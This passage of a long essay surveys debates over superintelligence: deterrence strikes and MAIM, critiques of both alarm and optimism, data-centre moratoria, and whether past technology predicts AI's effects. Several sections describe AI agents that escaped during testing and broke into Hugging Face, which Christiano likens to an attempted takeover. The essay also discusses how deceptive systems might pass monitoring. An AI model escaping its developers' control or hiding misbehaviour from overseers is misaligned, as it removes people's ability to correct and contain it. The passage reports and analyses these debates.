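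Yudkowsky would prefer the threat to work without a strike. Suppose it makes the country stop with probability *d*, which removes the danger, and the coalition attacks only if the country refuses. The threat then lowers expected deaths if *p* × (*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*) exceeds (1 − *d*) × *q* × *f*. With *e* = 0.2, *q* = 5% and *f* = 0.3, a threat that works 80% of the time lowers expected deaths once *p* exceeds about 0.36%. If it works only 10% of the time, *p* must exceed about 4.8%. This is a strong argument for clear warnings if they usually work.

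Critics doubt that threats of force would work on a nuclear power. If China told the United States to close its AI companies within six months or face strikes on its data centres, Washington would probably suspect a bluff, fear that giving in would invite further demands, and move the work somewhere safer. It might even speed up AI research in the hope of a military defence. North Korea is a convenient example because a small state facing the United States and China together would be in a much weaker position, but the threat looks least credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

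Finally, governments will estimate *p* differently. If several states could each strike alone, the one with the most alarming estimate would act first, even if the others were right to think that estimate mistaken. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce this danger but slow the response.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a ban. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every major power knew this, none would openly bid for dominance.

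They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival's project succeeds instead of retaliating after an attack. The main trigger would be fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion.

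States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only if milder steps failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that they keep the standoff stable by explaining these steps to each other in advance, building data centres away from cities, and developing inspections that can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium ineffective because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

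The reasoning behind MAIM does not depend on Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government would have even more reason to fear a rival's superintelligence if it fully expected the rival to control the system. This makes MAIM a more realistic prediction of how states behave, but a less reliable way to prevent extinction, because a state that objects only to its rival's superintelligence may still want its own.

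The most basic objection is that states may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold makes it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Research is also spread over many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to confirm it. If a rival stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, a government could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

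Such mistakes matter more when real bids are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and that intelligence services correctly flag 90% of them but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. If a real bid had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the *p* for a flagged project would be about 8%, barely above the 7.5% needed to justify a strike with a one in five chance of success. Believing that superintelligence is very dangerous therefore does not by itself justify bombing a suspicious building, though these figures are again only illustrative.

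Arnold also worries that states could race to strike first. A state that expects a rival to attack its AI project soon has a reason to attack earlier, and the rival knows this. Spying to check on a project can increase the danger, because the same spies could steal research that helps their own side build superintelligence sooner.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival sabotage it, since the project ends either way. A threat normally deters by making it worse to defy than to obey. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and winning the race is worth *V*. A state that tries anyway can expect (1 − *s*)*V*, which is more than it gets from stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even if *s* were 90%,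 it would expect a tenth of a very large prize. To deter it, rivals would need to threaten something beyond the project, which raises the risk of war. The calculation leaves out what the state spends on the attempt, but a government that believed the winner would rule the world would probably spend the money.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is useful even if a state continues its project. The state has to spend money protecting the project, which slows it down, and may choose a less risky method to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals also learn that it is determined to win. These benefits are real, but even together they are smaller than those of a standoff that prevents superintelligence.

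Wildeford also criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also question whether a victim would know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and that MAIM works even if nobody identifies the saboteur, because a project that keeps failing doesn't produce superintelligence. The second point is convincing about stopping a project but less so about avoiding war, because a state that can't identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

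The researcher David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if those projections proved wrong. They don't think a threat needs an exact trigger. The United States has never said precisely what kind of cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas an AI company can automate its research gradually and in private.

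Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much of this criticism applies to any race for superintelligence. They say poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that discussing the limits in advance should make a mistaken attack less likely. They are probably right about the incentives, but governments that follow their advice will prepare more ways to sabotage each other, which will make it easier to order an attack in a panic.

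Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the value of winning the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, so that the United States could withstand a rival reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the earlier calculation, resilience lowers *V*, the value of winning, and makes both cheating and preventive attack less tempting. It would help much less against a system that escaped its makers' control, since the danger would then come from the system itself.

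### Why campaigners reject private violence

Everything so far concerns decisions by governments, but an individual has also been accused of violence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. Authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of the attack, and say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), prosecutors say he described AI in his writings as a danger to humanity, warned of "impending extinction" and threatened executives at several AI companies.

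California's charges against him include attempted arson, attempted criminal threats, and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. They carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

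The two sides disagree mainly about his intentions and state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was in a mental health crisis, had no desire to harm anyone and had publicly called for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. She called the case a "property crime, at best" in The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a targeted attack and said she had evidence for the charges. By May officials still had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack, which may matter to a jury considering the attempted murder charge.

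Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June the police were trying to identify a woman they suspected of helping him. Her involvement has not been confirmed. On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had ruled on his guilt or motive, and the preliminary hearing would decide only whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

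PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Newsmax also reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

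Activists from Stop AI, a Californian protest group, illegally block the entrances of AI companies but describe themselves as committed to non-violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with the group. Stop AI said that he had renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Its response shows that the group took seriously the difference between breaking the law and endangering people.

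In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky argues that private violence would be useless as well as wrong. If someone attacked an executive, the company would appoint a replacement. If one company closed, its researchers would join competitors and Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In the inequality, *e* is practically zero for a private attack, so even a person certain that superintelligence will kill everyone has no reason to believe that the attack would save anybody.

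Yudkowsky relies on this argument because it should persuade even someone who has stopped listening to moral ones. Its weakness is that a desperate person might convince himself that his own attack would be the exception. Yudkowsky's distinction between law and private force gives a second reason to reject private violence. People can live with a short list of authorities whose rules they know, but they can't protect themselves from any stranger who decides that they are dangerous. He says he wants Altman to fear neither violence beyond the ordinary force of the law "nor fire in the night".

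Yudkowsky also says that movements which reject violence succeed more often. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, so the finding is only loosely relevant to AI. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40% confident that it backfires. Another commenter objected that violent movements which win often hide or justify what they did, so researchers may undercount their successes.

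Some opponents of AI regulation say that talk of extinction leads to attacks, whatever campaigners intend. Yudkowsky replies that some people in any large population will be mentally ill, and that society can't suppress every warning that one of them might misuse. He also complains that opponents invent quotations in which he calls for bombing data centres, when he asked for states to enforce an international ban. His complaint is fair, and the invented quotations are also a safety risk, since a disturbed reader is more likely to mistake them for permission. Campaigners still have some responsibility for how they speak, and those who say that everyone will die should also say that attacking people won't prevent it, as Yudkowsky did in April.

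## Critics who reject both optimism and alarm

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree on most questions about AI, but both expect it to become very powerful. Some critics doubt that it will, and expect it to spread through society about as slowly as electricity did. Others think talk of extinction or salvation draws attention away from people AI already harms. Many residents of American towns object to nearby data centres without having any particular view of AI's future.

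### Why powerful AI could spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral researcher there, made the case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

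They start by separating what AI can do from what people do with it. A laboratory invents a method, a company turns it into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work before they gain much. The last step is usually the slowest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factories gained from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

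Safety also slows the middle step. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which more driving provides data to improve the software and better software allows more driving. But that process took over two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise on public roads at full scale. Exam scores hide this gap between performance in tests and in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, so the score reveals little about whether GPT-4 could handle a client's case.

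Programming has since become a test of the argument, because AI now writes most of the code at some companies. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier many people expected that once this happened, output would increase dramatically and programmers would become obsolete. By his account, teams now release software moderately faster, the benefit to users is unclear, and companies still need programmers.

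If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, delay does less harm than Andreessen claims. When hospitals hold up the benefits of AI more than laboratories do, a six-month pause at the frontier delays those benefits by less than six months. But slow adoption doesn't protect against harms that can occur without wide adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce. An AI company that uses its own model to build the next one doesn't need to either. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom that essay replies, accepts their account of jobs but rejects their account of danger, which is a consistent position.

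### Control without superhuman overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against alarm rests on the claim that people who use AI will remain about as capable as AI alone. In their view, humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their brains, which have hardly changed since prehistory, and AI is another tool. Machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. In many other areas, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit.

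They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This partly meets Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, although people could disagree about what would disprove the second prediction. An AI that talked people into giving money to charity might not disprove it, because many people give willingly.

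If the predictions hold, supervising AI does not require outwitting a superintelligence. Engineers can use methods between trusting the model completely and having a person approve every action. They can give an agent access only to the files its task requires, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, or have a simpler, more reliable system monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

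In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that research could still show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might run red lights or steal, and that its owner would withdraw it long before giving it anything important to do. Yudkowsky worries about a deceptive system, which could pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. That is a reasonable hope while the monitoring systems are nearly as capable as the system they monitor. If one system became far more capable than the others, that hope would fail, as would the premise that people with AI can keep up.

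### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which covers licences for building powerful models, bans on open weights and limits on who may have advanced chips. They prefer resilience, preparations that limit the damage whatever its source. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence in email filters and browsers. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI.

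They see a dilemma in restricting open models. Open models spread power and let more people defend themselves, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Restrictions might contain it, but they concentrate the market in a few firms, so one flaw could affect every product built on the same model. They think policymakers can't settle the matter by multiplying probabilities, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the chance of extinction. That objection applies to every calculation that weighs a pause or an airstrike against lives lost, but a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy.

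In the 2026 essay, they demand stronger justification for a measure the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens companies because of what other people might do, and bypasses the legislature. They recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible. They also doubt that restriction achieves much, because published models are only a few months behind the best private ones.

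They describe the plan's weak point themselves. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, and the US government is bad at coordinating them, which is why a single order to an AI company looks so attractive. Nobody has done this work, so the plan offers little protection in the meantime. It also assumes that people survive the initial disaster and can recover.

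### What they changed their minds about

The Hugging Face break-in did not fit the essay well, because the agents escaped during testing, before any customer had adopted them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

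They still regard the break-in as mainly a failure of security. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented it with known methods, although controlling more capable agents will take new research. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies are run, which they consider a good way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. They also think the incident supports their view that AI changes continuously, because the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm.

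Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the break-in unfolded almost like an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim for full control. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He puts the chance of a takeover at about one in two if developers were to build AI as fast as they could.

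Both sides accept that people caught the agents this time but disagree about whether people will catch the next ones, so this incident can't decide between the two readings, though later ones could. Kapoor and Narayanan's reading will gain support if people keep discovering misbehaviour early and the damage stays small, and lose support if agents start hiding misbehaviour for longer or doing more harm before people catch them.

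The deeper disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this process will begin within two to ten years and produce models that make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework applies only "unless and until" such a break occurs. He doubts it will, because progress also depends on experiments, institutions and human judgement outside the laboratory. Even so, he wrote in September that a closed loop, without human oversight at any point, is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Sobel's bill would make automated AI research a crime, so a leading sceptic about superintelligence and campaigners for a ban now want the law to address the same activity.

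### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun thinks the AI companies are building the wrong kind of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, who both fear what AI may become. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that works on the kind of AI he favours.

LeCun argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the data used to train a language model with what a four-year-old has seen. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each has taken in 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives perhaps 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, which adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. The comparison is rough, since one moment of vision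 looks much like the next and children born blind also learn to reason. LeCun's own design would learn from video to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan.

He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1% and *n* at 5,000, that probability is less than 1%. This argument has become less convincing because it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and current models check their work, run the code they have written and try again. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept working through a great many steps.

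Language models could do harm even if they never reach human-level intelligence, because a program can take over a computer network without understanding the world as a child does. LeCun also expects machines to surpass people eventually. He believes people will be able to control them because engineers would build objectives and limits into the design, whereas a language model picks up its aims in training. Yudkowsky's prediction covers only systems made with something like present methods, so he and LeCun could both be right about language models and still disagree about what should replace them.

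### The argument from present harms

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object to the terms of the debate. Gebru, a computer scientist, led research on the ethics of AI at Google until the company forced her out in 2020. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 they and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models string words together without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training text and use a great deal of energy. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause cited the paper, and the four replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but complained that it stoked fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing.

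They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's writing and art, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few firms. That January, Time had reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that ChatGPT would avoid them, and a six-month pause in training would not have helped those workers.

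Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the charge of flattery in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They see promises of paradise and warnings of doom as two sides of the same sales pitch, since a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in. The language of danger can also excuse the companies that make AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The word makes it easy to forget that a company built the agent, gave it tools and left it badly guarded. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related complaint about the optimists in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They object that visions like Andreessen's, which describes AI as "our Philosopher's Stone", treat human institutions as impurities for the technology to dissolve.

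People who fear extinction reply that both dangers can be real, and that someone who worries about one can work on the other. They add that Turing described the fear in a 1951 lecture, before the AI companies existed, and that many who express it gain nothing from it. Coxon, for example, gave up his equity. Few other industries advertise by warning that their products may kill people who use them, and the warnings have led senators to introduce bills as well as attracting investors to Anthropic and OpenAI.

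Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. That counts against the strong version of Gebru and Bender's claim about distraction, at least for the public. Legislators' time is limited, however, and a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may well not get to wages or surveillance.

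The two camps' proposals also overlap. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe, because engineers can't test a system that has no defined purpose. They want companies to build systems for specific tasks instead. Hendrycks's pause is broadly similar in that it exempts narrow models, although he fears extinction and they consider such fears a distraction.

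### Neighbours against data centres

Opponents of data centres usually start with the cost of electricity. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). At an average of 1.2 kilowatts per American household, that is about 120 megawatts of continuous demand. The largest sites under construction will need well over ten times as much.

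Prices have risen most visibly on PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power stations to be available, and the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, or about $140 per person if shared equally. But new demand doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that average prices tended to fall, after inflation, in states where demand grew fastest, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Neighbours' bills rise when spare capacity runs out, or when a utility spreads the cost of new lines over everyone.

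Nationally, water is a smaller problem than the debate suggests. The same laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, roughly what the country draws from rivers and aquifers in 75 minutes. But a dry county with one aquifer and three proposed data centres could still run short. Residents also object to noise, diesel generators and the loss of farmland, when a finished data centre may employ only a hundred or so people.

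The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, answers with national figures. It credits data centres with supporting 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. These figures are generous, since such counts include suppliers and the shops where their workers spend their wages.

Governments were restricting data centres before ChatGPT existed. Amsterdam paused new ones in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator later stopped accepting new connections around Dublin. By 2024 data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban after residents protested against a secretive project. Maine's legislature passed a state moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for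 a project at a former paper mill. Elsewhere, cities have rewritten zoning rules and counties have changed water codes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that local resistance blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

Texas matters more because it had welcomed the industry. By late 2025, large users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect about 226 gigawatts to its main grid, more than two and a half times the grid's record demand. Many requests were speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one project. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals. A state can pause approvals for purely practical reasons, even if no official has an opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

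On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law and explicitly lifted the halt. The law would have to protect consumers from higher bills, prevent environmental harm, deal with lost jobs, require union labour and give the federal government oversight of AI. More than 230 organisations had asked for a moratorium the previous December, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, called it "China First". It had gained support by 17 November, when leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium after a midterm campaign in which data centres had been a major issue, as the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge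 a national moratorium* (2026) reports.

Opposition to data centres appeals to people well beyond those who follow AI. A farmer who wants to keep his well can sign the same petition as a campaigner who fears extinction. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) argues that the issue can unite conservative and liberal, rural and urban communities.

### What a building halt would slow

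A company can't use chips without a building and a power supply, so a shortage of either eventually limits training, but it limits other uses first. If a company's computing capacity would have doubled every year and a halt freezes it for two years, the company ends up with a quarter of the capacity it planned. If its largest training run takes up 10% of its machines, it can still make that run four times bigger by giving it 40% and making customers wait. A short halt might therefore hold back hospitals and small businesses that use existing models more than it holds back the frontier, which is nearly the reverse of what supporters of a ban on superintelligence want.

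The two movements would also accept different settlements. In March Trump got large technology companies to commit to developing their own power generation. If they paid the full cost, recycled their water and built far from homes, they would meet most local objections and still be free to train any model. More efficient chips please neighbours because they use less electricity for the same work, but they also allow more developers to build a dangerous model. When a county in Virginia rejects a project, the developer may move it to another state or to the Persian Gulf. That satisfies the neighbours, but supporters of a ban lose track of a site that inspectors would one day need to find.

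## Whether past technology predicts how AI turns out

Anyone judging what people would lose from a delay or a ban has to predict how AI will turn out, and the optimists base their prediction on history. Andreessen's point about earlier panics over electric lighting and cars is part of a broader induction from past cases. The argument is that technology has so far made human life better on balance, so AI, as a technology, will probably do so too.

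### Two centuries of improvement

The long-run figures strongly support the optimists. The table's estimates for 1800 come from the historian James Riley for life expectancy and the Gapminder foundation for child deaths. The table also uses recent United Nations figures and the Maddison Project's income series, which is adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries.

| World average | Then | Recently |
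|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 29 years (1800) | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% (1800) | 3.7% (2023) |
| Yearly income per person, in 2011 dollars | About $1,100 (1820) | About $15,200 (2018) |

The early figures are rough because few countries kept records, but no plausible error would reverse the trend. Technology wasn't the only cause. Governments also played a part, by paying for the clean water and vaccines that reached most people. A critic can't refute the induction just by listing bad inventions, because the averages already include the harm technology did. Machine guns, coal smoke, car crashes and two world wars all fall within these two centuries, and life expectancy still more than doubled.

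### Gains that came late

An average over two centuries can hide decades in which most people gained little. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that this happened in Britain during industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Machines took over the trade of hand-loom weavers, who then earned far less than before. In the 1840s life expectancy was about 25 years in Manchester, compared with about 41 across England and Wales.

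Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise automatically when workers produce more. Suppose ten workers make 100 shirts a day, and a machine then lets five of them make 150. Output per worker has tripled, from 10 shirts to 30. But the owner may have no use for a sixth worker, and so no reason to raise wages to attract one. Wages rise when a new technology also creates work that employers need people to do.

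In Britain that happened later. Allen finds that between 1840 and 1900 wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new industries such as the railways, which needed many kinds of worker, along with trade unions, a wider right to vote and laws on factory conditions. Historians still argue over the earlier period. Gregory Clark's wage figures show larger gains before 1840, and the wars with France and a fast-growing population probably held wages down too.

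The inference from past technology to AI still holds after this evidence, but it supports a less optimistic prediction. Someone who started work in 1780 was dead or very old when wages caught up, and the machines did not cause the political changes by themselves. Andreessen's account of jobs, in which competition for productive workers raises their pay, leaves out that delay. The British case isn't an argument for a halt either, because stopping the power loom in 1800 would also have postponed the later gains.

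### Electricity, the bomb or a rival species

Gains from technology still count when they come late. A more serious difficulty is deciding which earlier technologies resemble AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, whose failures are mostly local. When a faulty wire burns down a house, an investigator finds the cause, and the next building code forbids the fault. If AI is like electricity, it will cause accidents and people will learn from them.

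The history of nuclear weapons supports a less optimistic forecast. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but some have come close. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Because the eight decades without nuclear war depended partly on decisions like his, they are weaker evidence of safety than they would be if nothing had gone wrong.

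People who expect catastrophe often compare AI to a new species competing with humans. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread through Europe, although the climate may have contributed. Gorillas survive largely because people let them. The comparison is imperfect because AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and companies select models for usefulness, much as breeders selected dogs. It would fit better if AI systems built their own successors and acted for long periods without supervision.

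Asking whether an AI system acts without instructions, whether one failure can spread everywhere, and whether people can undo the damage helps more in choosing a forecast than calling AI a "technology" or a "species", which does not settle the matter. By those tests, the history of electricity is a good guide to AI in hospitals and offices, where people decide what to adopt, but a poor guide to a swarm of agents inside a laboratory, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

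### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn an unbroken record into a probability. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a new technology causes a disaster that ends humanity. Before looking at the record, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of 100 safe technologies in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, so high values of *p* become very unlikely once the record is known. Averaging *p* over the values that remain plausible gives

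∫ *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ d*p* = 1/102

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance that the next technology brings the first disaster is therefore about 1%. More generally, after *s* disasters in *n* cases, the rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next case.

A 1% risk of extinction is still large. On the most generous earlier estimate of AI's health benefits, a six-month delay would do as much good as harm if it removed about a fifth of that risk. So this simple form of the optimist's induction from past technology does not show that caution is a waste of time.

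Nor does the figure of 1% deserve much trust, because it depends on what one counts. The numbers of cases below are illustrations.

| What counts as a similar case | Cases | Disasters | Chance of disaster in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every notable invention | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Major technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Technologies that might kill most people, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses | 2 | 0 | 25% |
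| Other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The same formula gives anything from almost no risk to near-certain ruin, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which row is right. Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood the motion of the planets should be far more confident than the count of past sunrises suggested. Likewise, an understanding of how AI systems form their aims would be a better guide to the risk than any list of past inventions.

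### The disasters nobody could record

Another problem is that nobody would survive an extinction to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each develop 100 technologies, every one with a 1% chance of killing them all. The inhabitants of about 366 planets survive. Historians there look back on 100 technologies and no extinction, and so do historians on 1,000 other planets where technology was never dangerous. Because both groups have the same record, a historian can't use it to work out which kind of planet he lives on.

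In Laplace's calculation, this means replacing (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ with 1, since survivors always see a record without catastrophe, whatever the value of *p*. The estimate then stays at its initial value of one in two. That figure only reflects the initial assumption that every value of *p* was equally likely, so it isn't a forecast of catastrophe.

Philosophers disagree about whether to go that far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all 50 marksmen miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the planet example, nearly three times as many planets survive in the safe group (1,000 against 366), so a historian who doesn't know which group his planet is in has some reason to think it is in the safe one.

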